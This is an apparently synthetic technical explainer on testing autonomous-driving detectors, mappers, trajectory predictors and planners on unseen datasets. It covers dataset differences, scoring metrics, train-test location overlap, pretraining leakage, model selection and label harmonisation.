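# Testing driving perception and trajectory models on unseen datasets and sensors

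## Driving models, their datasets and what zero-shot transfer means

Automated vehicles depend on software, now mostly machine-learning models, to detect nearby road users, predict their motion and choose a path among them. Engineers record hours of driving, label the recordings (with the position of every car, for instance) and train a neural network to reproduce the labels. Researchers then usually test the network on recordings they held back from the same dataset, which a single company or university collected with one type of vehicle in a few cities. A good score shows that the model works on that vehicle in those cities, but not whether it works on a different car in a different country.

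In a cross-dataset test, researchers take a model trained on one dataset (the source) and run it on another (the target), which was recorded with different sensors in different places. The test measures zero-shot transfer if no one has used the target to train, tune or correct the model. Performance can drop severely. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that a car detector trained on German recordings scored 11.9 out of 100 on the easiest cars in a US dataset, while the same detector trained on US data scored 85.3.

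### What cameras and LiDAR record

A camera records a grid of colour values many times a second. Its images show edges, colours and lighting in detail, which helps a model tell classes of object apart, but they do not measure distance directly. The model has to infer distance from the apparent size of objects and the geometry of the camera rig, which covers the number of cameras on the vehicle and their positions, directions and lenses.

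LiDAR measures distance directly, by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Each reflection gives one point in three-dimensional space. The files may also store the strength of the reflection, which depends partly on the surface the pulse hit. A typical roof scanner spins a vertical stack of lasers, called beams. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) used a scanner with 32 beams spread between 30 degrees below the horizon and 10 degrees above it. It turns 20 times a second and reaches about 70 metres.

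The resulting point cloud is precise but sparse, and it thins quickly with distance. An object three metres from the nuScenes car returns up to 12,000 points, and one 80 metres away at most about 100. Scanners also differ widely. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) count an average of 34,000 points per frame in nuScenes and 177,000 in their own Waymo Open Dataset, which combines five LiDARs.

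### Four kinds of model

A 3D object detector takes a point cloud, camera images or both, and outputs a list of boxes. Seven numbers describe each box: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction it faces. The detector also gives each box a class, such as pedestrian, and a confidence score.

A point-cloud segmenter assigns a class to every LiDAR point instead of drawing boxes, so it can also label things without a clear outline, such as road surface or vegetation. SemanticKITTI, a set of labels that researchers later added to the KITTI recordings, sorts the points into 28 classes.

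Trajectory predictors work from a track for each road user (past positions, speeds and headings) and a detailed map of the lanes, rather than directly from sensor data. In *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), the model receives five seconds of history and must predict the next six seconds. Most predictors output several possible futures, often six, with a probability for each. A change of scanner affects these models only through the quality of the tracks.

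An end-to-end planner turns sensor data directly into a path for its own vehicle. In the *NAVSIM* (2024) benchmark, the planner receives a merged point cloud and images from eight cameras, covering up to the past 1.5 seconds. It also receives the vehicle's speed and acceleration and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It outputs the vehicle's positions and headings over the next four seconds. Many other planners use tracks and a map instead of sensor data, as predictors do.

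### The datasets, and why their makers worked apart

Each public dataset reflects the fleet and the aims of the group that recorded it. The KITTI team fitted a station wagon with cameras and a laser scanner and drove it around Karlsruhe to create tests for stereo vision, motion estimation and object detection. Seven years later, the nuScenes team added radar, night and rain scenes, and labels all around the car, which KITTI lacked. Sun and colleagues sought wider geographic coverage. For motion prediction, Houston, Chen and colleagues (*One Thousand and One Hours*, 2020) recorded as many hours as they could on one route, and Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, 2021) searched Waymo's recordings for interacting road users. Wilson and colleagues concentrated on rare object types. The robotaxi company Motional drove the routes its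 own service would use, and Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024) turned those drives into nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners.

| Dataset | Places | Side of the road | Sensors or input | Size | Main task | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe and surroundings | Right | 4 cameras, one 64-beam LiDAR | 7,481 training and 7,518 test frames | 3D detection | KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* |
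| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | Right in Boston, left in Singapore | 6 cameras, one 32-beam LiDAR, 5 radars | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | 3D detection, tracking | Caesar and colleagues |
| Lyft Level 5, perception | Palo Alto | Right | 7 cameras, 3 LiDARs | 366 scenes, 2.5 hours | 3D detection | Caesar and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Lyft Level 5, prediction | One 6.8-mile route | Right | Tracks and map | 170,000 scenes of 25 s, 1,118 hours | Trajectory prediction | Houston and colleagues |
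| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | Right | 5 cameras, 5 LiDARs | 1,150 scenes of 20 s at first | 3D detection, tracking | Sun and colleagues |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | Right | Tracks and map | About 104,000 segments of 20 s, 574 hours | Trajectory prediction | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Argoverse 2 Sensor | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington | Right | 9 cameras, two 32-beam LiDARs | 1,000 scenes of 15 s | 3D detection | Wilson and colleagues |
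| Argoverse 2 Motion Forecasting | The same six cities | Right | Tracks and map | 250,000 scenarios of 11 s | Trajectory prediction | Wilson and colleagues |
| nuPlan | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | Right in the US, left in Singapore | Tracks and map; camera and LiDAR data for 128 hours | 1,282 hours | Planning | Karnchanachari and colleagues |
| NAVSIM | A selection from nuPlan | As nuPlan | 8 cameras, 5 merged LiDARs | 103,000 training and 12,000 test samples | End-to-end planning | *NAVSIM* |

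The groups that made these datasets had little reason to match a competitor's file formats, class lists or time lengths. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), which had to reconcile several of the trajectory datasets, describes them as developed in isolation. One exception is Lyft's perception dataset, which follows the nuScenes file format, although the sensors differ. Its present owner, Woven Planet, says it uses the format for compatibility with earlier work.

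The dataset names in this table can be ambiguous. "Lyft" can mean either of two unrelated collections. Waymo's perception dataset has grown since its release, and Waymo now lists 2,030 segments. Many readers will see nuPlan described as 1,500 hours, a figure that Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) announced in *nuPlan* before the release, but the later paper reports 1,282. A transfer result therefore needs to give each dataset's version as well as its name.

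All of these collections are small by industrial standards. *STELLAR* (2026) reports 3D detectors trained on more than 50 million driving examples, while the first Waymo Open release contained 230,000 labelled LiDAR frames. Researchers still rely on the public sets because others can repeat the test. For example, *BLUE* (2026), a paper on planners that also process language, uses NAVSIM.

### How the scores work

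Detection scores depend on a rule for deciding whether a predicted box matches a real object. The usual rule sets a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Suppose a car is 4 metres long and the predicted box has the right size and direction but sits 1 metre too far forward. The boxes share 3 metres of length and together cover 5, so the IoU is 0.6. This is below the 0.7 threshold that KITTI and Waymo use for cars, so the detection doesn't count as a match. For segmenters, researchers compute the same ratio over labelled points instead of volumes.

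Average precision (AP) then combines two quantities. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. The scorer goes down the list of detections from the most to the least confident, notes precision and recall at each step, and computes

AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,

where p(r) is the best precision the detector reaches at recall r or higher. Take a scene with four cars and a detector whose first, second and fourth detections are correct, whose third is false, and which misses the last car. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then drops to zero, which gives an AP of about 69. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes, matching thresholds or both.

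Two AP figures are comparable only if they use the same matching rule. nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of IoU, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule because IoU penalises small position errors heavily when objects are small. A pedestrian box 0.7 metres wide that is off by 0.7 metres sideways has an IoU of zero, but it counts as a match at three of the four nuScenes thresholds.

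The basic measure for trajectories is displacement error, the distance in metres between predicted and recorded positions. If a forecast is off by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres after one, two and three seconds, its average displacement error (ADE) is 1.0 metre and its final displacement error (FDE) is 1.5 metres. When a model outputs K futures, benchmarks generally score only the closest one and report minADE or minFDE, often with K as a subscript. With K = 6, five forecasts can be absurd without affecting the score. Argoverse 2 compensates with brier-minFDE, which adds (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability the model gave its closest forecast. If p = 0.4, a final error of 1.5 becomes 1.86.

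Displacement error suits planners less well, because a path can differ from the human driver's and still be safe. It is used in open-loop testing, which compares a planned path with a recorded one. In closed-loop testing, a simulated or real vehicle follows the plan, and the score depends on what happens as a result.

### What a withheld test split leaves unchanged

Benchmark organisers guard against memorisation by keeping the labels of a test split on their own server, so that competitors cannot train on them. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, point out that this split still shares its sensor setup, map format, track processing, geography and rules for choosing scenes with the training data. For example, the makers of Argoverse 2 divided their scenarios into training, validation and test sets at random, so all six cities can appear in both the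 training and test sets.

Waymo took its test scenes from a separate geographic area, but with the same vehicles and labelling process. An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that even a short move can lower detection scores. They trained one detector on San Francisco and another on suburban scenes from Phoenix and Mountain View, then tested both on suburban validation scenes. The score was AP with a deduction for boxes that face the wrong way. On vehicles, the suburban detector scored 44.0 and the San Francisco detector 36.7, although San Francisco supplied more labelled vehicles for training. The gap was similar for vehicles in San Francisco, where the San Francisco detector scored 49.2 and the suburban detector 42.5. For pedestrians in San Francisco the gap was much larger, with scores of 47.6 and 29.7, but the suburban training data held only about a tenth as many pedestrian labels,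 which may explain much of the difference.

The rules for selecting scenes can affect a benchmark as much as geography does. To exclude trivial driving, NAVSIM omits every scene in which simply holding speed and direction scored above 0.8 on its scale for safe, comfortable progress. It also omits scenes where the human driver scored below 0.8, since these often contained labelling errors. This filtering lowered the score for holding speed and direction from 79% to 22% and raised the human drivers' score from 91% to 95%. It applies to both training and test data. A planner's NAVSIM score therefore measures performance on difficult scenes with clean labels, neither of which is plentiful in ordinary driving data.

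### Zero-shot transfer and its neighbours

The simplest cross-dataset experiment is direct transfer, in which the tester runs a source-trained model on the target dataset without modifying it. Like many other papers, *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) compares the resulting score with that of the same model trained on the target's own training set. Papers often call this target-trained reference the oracle. The generalisation gap is the transferred model's shortfall against a stated reference.

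Domain adaptation changes the model using data or statistics from the target, sometimes with very little information. Wang and colleagues corrected their detectors using only the average size of cars in the target region, which they suggest one could get from sales figures or vehicle registrations. This raised AP on easy cars by up to 41.4 points. The correction is useful, but the result is no longer zero-shot because it relies on information about the target. Few-shot tuning goes further and continues training on a small number of labelled target examples.

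A test of a model trained on several datasets is zero-shot only if no information from the target dataset entered the model, however the paper labels its method. Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained on several datasets together and tested on one they left out, so their test is zero-shot. Feng and colleagues trained on all the datasets in their framework, more than two million samples, and reached first place on the nuScenes leaderboard. Since nuScenes was among the training data, that ranking is evidence that more data helps, but it doesn't measure performance on unseen datasets.

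### Five kinds of difference

Soum-Fontez and colleagues divide the differences between LiDAR datasets into sensors, geography, weather and class definitions. Predictors and planners also depend on driving habits and how scenes are selected, so covering all four kinds of model takes five categories: sensor, place (including weather and time of day), behaviour, annotation and scene selection.

Sensor differences affect how an object appears in the data. The average bounding box around a car contains 108 LiDAR points in nuScenes and 530 in Waymo Open. Camera coverage also differs. The six nuScenes cameras cover the full circle, while Waymo's five cover about 50 degrees each and leave the rear out of view.

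The objects in a driving dataset depend on where it was recorded. Miami has 15 times as many motorcycles and mopeds as Detroit in winter, according to Wilson and colleagues. Car sizes also differ, with the average car measuring 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 metres in KITTI and 4.6 × 2.1 × 1.7 metres in Waymo Open. A detector that located a typical Waymo car perfectly but gave it KITTI dimensions would therefore reach an IoU of only 0.57 and fail the 0.7 threshold.

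Behaviour covers differences in what road users do on the same kind of street. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention double parking in Boston, local customs in Pittsburgh about who goes first in a left turn, and crowded casino drop-off points in Las Vegas. Most of this matters little for detection, but a predictor that has learned one city's habits may forecast the wrong manoeuvre in another.

Annotation differences can lower a model's score even when it has perceived the scene correctly. KITTI's annotators labelled only objects in front of the car. Waymo Open puts cars and trucks in one vehicle class, while ONCE, a dataset from Chinese cities, separates them. ONCE's cyclist boxes enclose only the bicycle, whereas KITTI's include the rider. Trajectory datasets also differ in the standard length of history, which is five seconds in Argoverse 2, two in nuScenes and about one in Waymo Open Motion.

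Driving datasets differ in how their scenes were selected. The nuScenes team picked 1,000 interesting scenes by hand. Ettinger and colleagues queried a far larger archive for merges, lane changes and unprotected turns. Houston and colleagues recorded the same few miles repeatedly.

Two datasets usually differ in several of these ways at once, and the effects can mask one another. Cars in ONCE have more points on average than cars in KITTI (424 against 253), although ONCE was recorded with a 40-beam scanner and KITTI with a 64-beam one. Soum-Fontez and colleagues attribute this to the narrow, dense streets in ONCE's Chinese recordings, where other cars are closer to the scanner.

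## Keeping the target data out of training

Before measuring a drop in performance, a tester has to establish that the target is new to the model. The first step is to write down the claim, because researchers use "unseen" and "zero-shot" for tests of very different strictness. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What is new at test time | What the model or its designers may have met before |
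|---|---|---|
| Unseen recordings | The drives | The same streets, cities and sensors |
| Unseen streets | The drives and the roads | The same cities and sensors |
| Unseen cities | The whole road network | The same sensors and labelling rules |
| Unseen dataset, with help from the target | Sensors, labelling rules and usually places | Target statistics, or target scores that guided a choice |
| Unseen dataset, zero-shot | Sensors, labelling rules and usually places | Whatever the pretraining images contained |
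| Unseen dataset, zero-shot with audited pretraining | Sensors, labelling rules and usually places | Nothing that the audit could find |

Only the last two rows are zero-shot transfer, although papers sometimes use the term for the fourth as well.

The table lists "usually places" because a new dataset does not guarantee new streets. nuScenes and nuPlan both cover Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 shares Pittsburgh with nuPlan and Palo Alto with Lyft's perception data. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested planners trained on NAVSIM, a selection from nuPlan, in a simulator based on nuScenes. Those planners may have been trained on some of the same junctions, although the cameras were new to them. A tester can check for this overlap by converting the vehicle positions of both datasets to one coordinate system and measuring the distance from each test frame to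 the nearest training frame.

### Shared streets in online map construction

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in online map construction, where a model draws the road layout around the car from its sensor data. The model outputs lines for lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings, usually within an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a threshold distance of a real one, and mAP averages over the three line types and thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

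Roads stay the same between drives, so a model that recognises a building or a sign can recall the lane layout from training instead of inferring it from the image. The nuScenes and Argoverse 2 splits were designed for moving objects such as cars and pedestrians, which change between drives. They keep each recorded drive within one set, but another drive down the same street can end up in a different set.

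Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *StreamMapNet*, measured the resulting overlap by area. They marked all ground within 30 metres of the vehicle's positions and found that 0.79 of the 0.92 square kilometres in the nuScenes validation set also lay in the training area, which is 85%. For Argoverse 2 the figure was 54%. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, counted frames instead. In nuScenes, 79.4% of validation frames lay within 5 metres of a training frame, and in Argoverse 2 the share was 45.0%. (Their count for the nuScenes test set was 85.5%, which readers can easily confuse with the area figure for the validation set.)

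The counts differ partly because they use different radii. If a validation car passes 20 metres to the side of the only nearby training position, the 30-metre circles around the two positions share 58% of their area, but the frame is too far away to count under the 5-metre rule. The area count also includes each piece of ground only once, whereas the frame count gives more weight to places where cars drove often or stood still. The frame count shows how often almost the same view could have appeared in training, and the area count shows how much of the map could have appeared in the training labels.

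Yuan and colleagues adopted a nuScenes split that Roddick and Cipolla had drawn by neighbourhood and made a new split for Argoverse 2, which cut the overlap by area to 11% in nuScenes and 0% in Argoverse 2. Lilja and colleagues found the neighbourhood split too coarse because it limits the variety within each set. They drew smaller regions by hand so that every set contained residential, commercial and industrial areas, and they split nuScenes drives where they crossed a region's border. In their Near Extrapolation split, 0.9% of nuScenes validation frames and no Argoverse 2 validation frames are within 5 metres of a training frame.

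A second set of splits, Far Extrapolation, holds out whole cities, except in nuScenes, where the held-out areas are districts of Singapore and at least one other Singapore district stays in the training set.

Lilja and colleagues then trained and tested existing models on the original and the redrawn splits. With Near Extrapolation, mAP fell by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. MapTRv2, a widely used mapping model, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. With Far Extrapolation, it averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

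One of their experiments suggests that memorizing the training streets accounts for much of this drop. Mapping researchers normally train on two nuScenes frames per second, but the dataset has enough position data to use four times as many. The extra frames raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, where the test returns to the training streets, but by at most 0.7 on the Near Extrapolation split, where it doesn't.

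The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, but some conclusions about design changed. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task had added 3.2 points on the original nuScenes split. It added nothing on the redrawn Argoverse 2 split, and Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain on the redrawn nuScenes split. Developers who tuned their models on the original split may therefore have kept components that mainly helped the models recognise places.

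Unfamiliar road shapes also contribute to the fall. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, observe that streets far from the training data tend to have less familiar layouts. To separate the two effects, they split validation frames into those within 5 metres of the training data and those farther away, then matched the groups so that their road shapes were equally familiar. MapTRv2's median shape error was still 25% higher in the far group on nuScenes and 7% higher on Argoverse 2. For MapQR, another mapping model, it was 57% higher on nuScenes. The effect of memorisation is probably larger than these percentages suggest, because a frame 10 metres from a training frame counts as far but shows much the same street.

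However, road shape also matters in its own right. Hubbertz and colleagues built another Argoverse 2 split in which validation roads resemble training roads as little as possible. MapTRv2 scored 34.1 mAP on it, compared with 49.5 on Near Extrapolation.

### Which splits mapping papers use in 2026

Papers still don't share a single standard split. *D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) and *AerialFusionMapNet* (Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues, 2026) mainly use the nuScenes split that Yuan and colleagues adopted, now generally known as the StreamMapNet split. *PredMapNet* (2026) and *ReSMap* (2026) report results on both the original split and a non-overlapping one. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses Near Extrapolation by default and also reports results on the other two.

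Published figures for the overlap left in the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes disagree. Besides the 11% by area, Zheng and colleagues report 2.1%, while Hubbertz and colleagues find no validation frame within 5 metres of a training frame. Versions of a split can differ slightly between code repositories, so a tester should measure the overlap in the exact list of frames they use.

The next table shows nuScenes mAP for seven mapping models. All figures come from Zheng and colleagues except MapTRv2's score on the StreamMapNet split, which Shon and colleagues quote.

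| Model | Original split | StreamMapNet split | Near Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 50.3 | 20.9 | 19.0 |
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 29.9 | 26.7 |
| DAMap | 62.8 | not reported | 25.5 |
| StreamMapNet | 63.4 | 33.9 | 26.1 |
| AugMapNet | 63.6 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 40.3 | 27.5 |
| MapLightning | 77.7 | 45.8 | 35.3 |

MapTracker's lead over AugMapNet shrinks from 12.5 points on the original split to 2.0 and then to nothing. DAMap and StreamMapNet both score higher than MapTRv2 on the original split but lower on Near Extrapolation. The original-split scores come from separate papers, whereas Zheng and colleagues retrained these models themselves for Near Extrapolation. Differences in training may therefore explain the smaller reversals, but MapTracker's lost lead looks too large to be explained this way.

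### Testing whether a model has memorised places

Distance counts show only that a model could have memorised the test locations. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) looked for evidence of memorisation in planners on NAVSIM, where 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They redrew the split to reduce this share to 0.2%, then trained one version of each planner on the original training set and another on the new one. For two of the planners, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, they averaged scores over three training runs per version.

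Scoring each version on its own test set hid most of the effect. DiffusionDrive, which uses cameras and LiDAR, lost 2.1 points out of 100, and the camera-only Latent TransFuser lost 0.3. A planner that uses only its own vehicle's motion and no sensors gained 2.3 points, which suggests that the two splits differed in other ways besides overlap. Poh and colleagues then scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on. On these scenes, DiffusionDrive lost 6.1 points, Latent TransFuser 3.8 and the sensor-free planner 1.5.

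The sensor-free planner acts as a control because it cannot recognise a place. Its loss indicates how much the change of training data alone reduces performance. The researchers also divided the scenes by whether a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where one had and 0.7 where none had, a loss statistically indistinguishable from zero.

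Road hidden from every camera provides more direct evidence. DiffusionDrive also draws a map, using only the current moment's sensor data. After training on the original split, it drew hidden road about as accurately as visible road, with IoUs of 0.65 and 0.66. After training on the new split, it reached 0.48 on hidden road and 0.54 on visible road. This comparison is more informative than a single correct guess, because a model can sometimes infer a hidden lane divider from the width of the road, as Lilja and colleagues note.

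Löwens and colleagues thought memorised locations were unlikely to explain planners' scores. According to Poh and colleagues, they removed Pittsburgh from the NAVSIM training data and saw no drop in the score of a planner called DrivoR. Löwens and colleagues' benchmark included a stage with rendered views from positions off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with two other planners on recorded scenes, and scores in Pittsburgh fell by about 11 points. Both results could hold if memory helps most when the test car is exactly where a training car once was, but nobody has yet established whether the effect persists in re-rendered views.

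Many researchers consider overlap less harmful for object detection, since the objects move, and Zheng and colleagues keep the original nuScenes split for that task. There is little evidence for this view. Poh and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, a model that detects objects, draws a map and plans a path, on a redrawn nuScenes split. Its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3 and its detection mAP from 41.8 to 32.8. However, the two versions were validated on different scenes, so the detection loss may partly reflect harder scenes.

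Researchers who claim to test on unseen streets should publish their lists of training and test scenes, the minimum distance they set between the two, and the share of test frames that fall within it. Even better, they can report separate scores for test frames near the training locations and those farther away, so readers can see whether proximity helped.

### Target information in the inputs and corrections

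A clean split doesn't help if the model receives information about the test location along with its sensor data. Shon and colleagues give their mapping model lane centre lines from the datasets' own maps. On the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes, the model scored 44.8, beating the best earlier method in their comparison by 9.2 points. When they withheld the centre lines at test time, it scored 37.8 and the lead shrank to 2.2 points. A version that received a full map, including the lines it had to draw, scored 80.7 with that map and 38.4 without it.

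Such an input is legitimate if the cars will have it on the road, but most of the score then does not measure how well the model perceives an unfamiliar street. The aerial photographs that Lengerer and colleagues add to the camera images are a milder case, because a developer can buy them for a new city without driving there. In either case, a test report should list every input and give a score without the extra ones.

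Target statistics are harder to spot. Wang and colleagues stated that they corrected their detectors using mean car size, but similar information can enter unnoticed through default box sizes, an assumed sensor height or the averages used to scale the input. A tester can compare the configuration files for the source and target runs and rerun the model with the source values. The tester should also state where each changed value came from. The positions of a car's own sensors are normally known, so using them is harmless, but using a box size computed from target labels makes the test a form of domain adaptation.

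### What pretraining does to the word "unseen"

Most camera models start from a backbone, a network that has already learned general visual features from a large image collection. Zheng and colleagues report that their mapping model started from a network trained on ImageNet and their object detector from one trained on COCO. Both datasets are fixed public collections of everyday photographs, so anyone can search them for images from the target dataset.

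Some newer backbones are trained on hundreds of millions of web images, and their developers do not always publish a list of those images. Driving datasets are public and their images appear in papers, tutorials and code repositories, so a large web collection may well include some of them. It may also include many photographs of the same streets taken with other cameras. Unlabelled images can teach a network what nuScenes camera images or Boston junctions look like, but not where the bounding boxes belong. Copies of annotated frames would be a more serious leak because they also show the labels.

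If the pretraining collection is available, a developer can compute a compact fingerprint of every target image and search the collection for near matches, including resized or cropped copies. If it isn't, the developer can use training code and logs to show only that no target recording or label was used after pretraining. Dates may also rule out earlier exposure. If the backbone's weights were final before the target dataset was released, the backbone cannot have learned from it unless the images circulated earlier.

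New datasets are valuable because older backbones cannot have been trained on them. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) present one such dataset, KITScenes, in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*. They keep test scenes at least 50 metres from the training and validation scenes, and they withhold all map data for the test split, which they describe as a first in online mapping. However, older backbones may still have been trained on earlier photographs of the same streets.

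If a developer can neither search the pretraining data for target images nor rule out overlap by date, they can train the same driving model from two backbones, one with a published list of pretraining images and one without. If the backbone without a list helps much more on an old public target than on new private recordings of similar difficulty, it may plausibly have seen the public target during pretraining, though remaining differences in difficulty could also explain the result. The developer can then accurately claim only "no target data after pretraining", and should give the backbone's name and version.

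### Choosing a model without looking at the target

The target data can also influence a model that never trained on it. Developers save many versions of a network, called checkpoints, during training and try many settings. If they pick the checkpoint or settings that score best on the target, they are using the target's labels to choose the model, even though those labels never change its weights.

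Chance alone makes the best-scoring checkpoint look better than it is. If 20 equally good checkpoints had independent scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score would be 1.9 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one training run resemble one another, so the overestimate is usually smaller. Separate runs can differ by much more. In the Pittsburgh experiment, Poh and colleagues trained Latent TransFuser three times with the city and three times without it. Leaving the city out lowered the score by 5.4 to 14.8 points, depending on which two runs they compared.

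Domain generalisation research studies how to train models for kinds of data absent from training. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until its authors specify how to select the model. The simplest rule they consider is to hold back part of every training dataset and select on those parts. A stricter rule leaves out each training dataset in turn, picks the settings with the best average score across the left-out datasets, and then retrains on all of them. They also consider selecting on the test data itself, which they call "oracle" selection, and ask authors to label such results clearly. In transfer papers, "oracle" instead means a model trained on the target.

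When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave all methods the same tuning effort, ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as the specialised methods. Some of the progress reported earlier may therefore have come from uneven tuning.

When a driving model has several source datasets, holding one out simulates an unseen target better than holding out cities, because each held-out dataset brings new sensors and labelling rules. With a single source, a developer can hold out cities instead and average the results over them, as Lilja and colleagues do with Far Extrapolation. This favours settings that work on new streets, but it cannot identify settings that work with new sensors, because the same fleet recorded all the cities.

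Mapping researchers disagree about whether a separate test set is worth having. Yuan and colleagues made only training and validation sets because they argue that a test set cannot be fair when its maps are public. Lilja and colleagues want a test set that nobody tunes on. A separate set still protects honest developers from gradually overfitting to the validation set through repeated choices, even though public labels make cheating possible.

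Such choices are routine in recent papers. Zheng and colleagues tried eight combinations of model size and number of input frames on nuScenes, scoring from 30.1 to 35.3, and reported the best as their main result. Their conclusion still holds, because even the weakest combination beat the strongest rival's 27.5. Lengerer and colleagues chose among four image encoders by their scores on the same split used for the reported results. The top two were only 0.4 points apart, too small a difference to call one encoder better.

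Choosing settings or checkpoints by their scores on the target data leaves few traces in the finished model. An outsider can look for settings or checkpoints that differ between targets, and for tables that compare design options on the target itself. Developers can remove the doubt by fixing the selection rule before the first target run, reporting how many times they scored a model on the target, and reporting the last checkpoint's score alongside the score of any checkpoint they picked. If they have already tuned on the target, they can freeze the model and repeat the test on a dataset they have not used.

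## Reconciling labels and coordinate frames between perception datasets

A detector learns the conventions of its training labels as well as what cars look like, so a correct detection can count as an error on a dataset that follows different conventions. To prevent this, testers convert both datasets to common formats, labels and ranges before scoring. This is called harmonisation. Some conversions are simple geometry, but others determine which objects the test covers.

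### Origin, field of view and range

A box's position is measured from an origin, which may be at the LiDAR, at a camera or on the ground. In *CoIn3D*, Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) test camera-based detectors across nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft with the origin on the ground below the centre of the rear axle. Soum-Fontez and colleagues shift each LiDAR dataset vertically and convert its axes to match KITTI's.

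A small error in height can greatly lower a detection score. Suppose a predicted box around a car 1.5 metres tall is correct except that it is 0.3 metres too high. The predicted and true boxes share 1.2 metres of height and together cover 1.8, so the IoU is 0.67 and the detection fails the 0.7 threshold. The nuScenes matching rule ignores height, so it would not penalise the error. A tester can catch it by drawing the converted boxes over the point cloud and checking that they rest on the road. Correcting for height keeps the test zero-shot. Reflection strength is harder to convert because each dataset uses a proprietary encoding, and Soum-Fontez and colleagues left it out.

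KITTI labels only objects in the front view, so correctly detecting a car behind the vehicle counts as a false positive. Soum-Fontez and colleagues removed the KITTI points outside the camera's view. Wang and colleagues applied KITTI's restriction to their other datasets, keeping only objects whose boxes had at least one of their eight corners inside the front image. Waymo's labels include cars outside its cameras' view, and each one counts as a miss for a camera model unless the tester removes its label.

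Range limits can be hidden inside other rules. KITTI sorts cars into Easy, Moderate and Hard by how much of the car is visible and how tall it appears in the image, with a minimum of 40 pixels for Easy and 25 for the other two. Pixel height stands in for distance, but it also depends on the camera. Wang and colleagues converted it with

D = f × H / h,

where D is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, H the car's real height and h its height in the image. An average KITTI car, 1.53 metres tall, appears 40 pixels tall at 27 metres, which they rounded up to 30. With the focal lengths that Kuang and colleagues list and the average car heights in each dataset, the same 40 pixels correspond to about 54 metres in nuScenes and 92 metres in Waymo. An "Easy" Waymo car could therefore be more than three times as far away as an "Easy" KITTI car.

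The 25-pixel limit would convert to about 43 metres, but Wang and colleagues chose 70 metres because most labelled KITTI cars lie within that distance. The longer range made KITTI's Moderate level harder, and a KITTI-trained detector's AP on KITTI fell from 74.7 to 68.9. On Easy nuScenes cars, switching from pixel to distance limits raised the same nuScenes-trained detector's AP from 21.3 to 38.1. Harmonisation doesn't necessarily shrink the generalisation gap. On Easy Waymo cars, the KITTI-trained detector trailed the Waymo-trained one by 61 AP points under the pixel limits and 73 under the distance limits.

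Researchers also need to state the shape of a range limit. Kuang and colleagues score objects between −50 and 50 metres. If this limit applies to both ground axes, it forms a square whose corners are 71 metres from the car. A 50-metre radius would exclude those corners.

### Class lists

Wang and colleagues scored only cars and counted detected trucks as false positives, so a detector trained on Waymo's single vehicle class, which includes trucks, loses precision on other datasets when it detects trucks as vehicles. Matching class names doesn't solve this, because annotators can apply the same names differently. They note that the Argoverse annotators labelled Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while the nuScenes annotators labelled some of them as trucks.

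The simplest way to reconcile mismatched labels is to merge detailed classes into a broad one. Kuang and colleagues merge nuScenes cars, trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles into "car" for all their transfers except Lyft to nuScenes, presumably because Lyft's labels already separate cars from larger vehicles. A score on nuScenes therefore covers buses when the detector was trained on Waymo but not when it was trained on Lyft. The paper gives the same reference score for both, an mAP of 0.475 from a detector trained on nuScenes. Unless the two class definitions produce identical scores, one of the gaps between transferred detector and reference compares detectors on different tasks.

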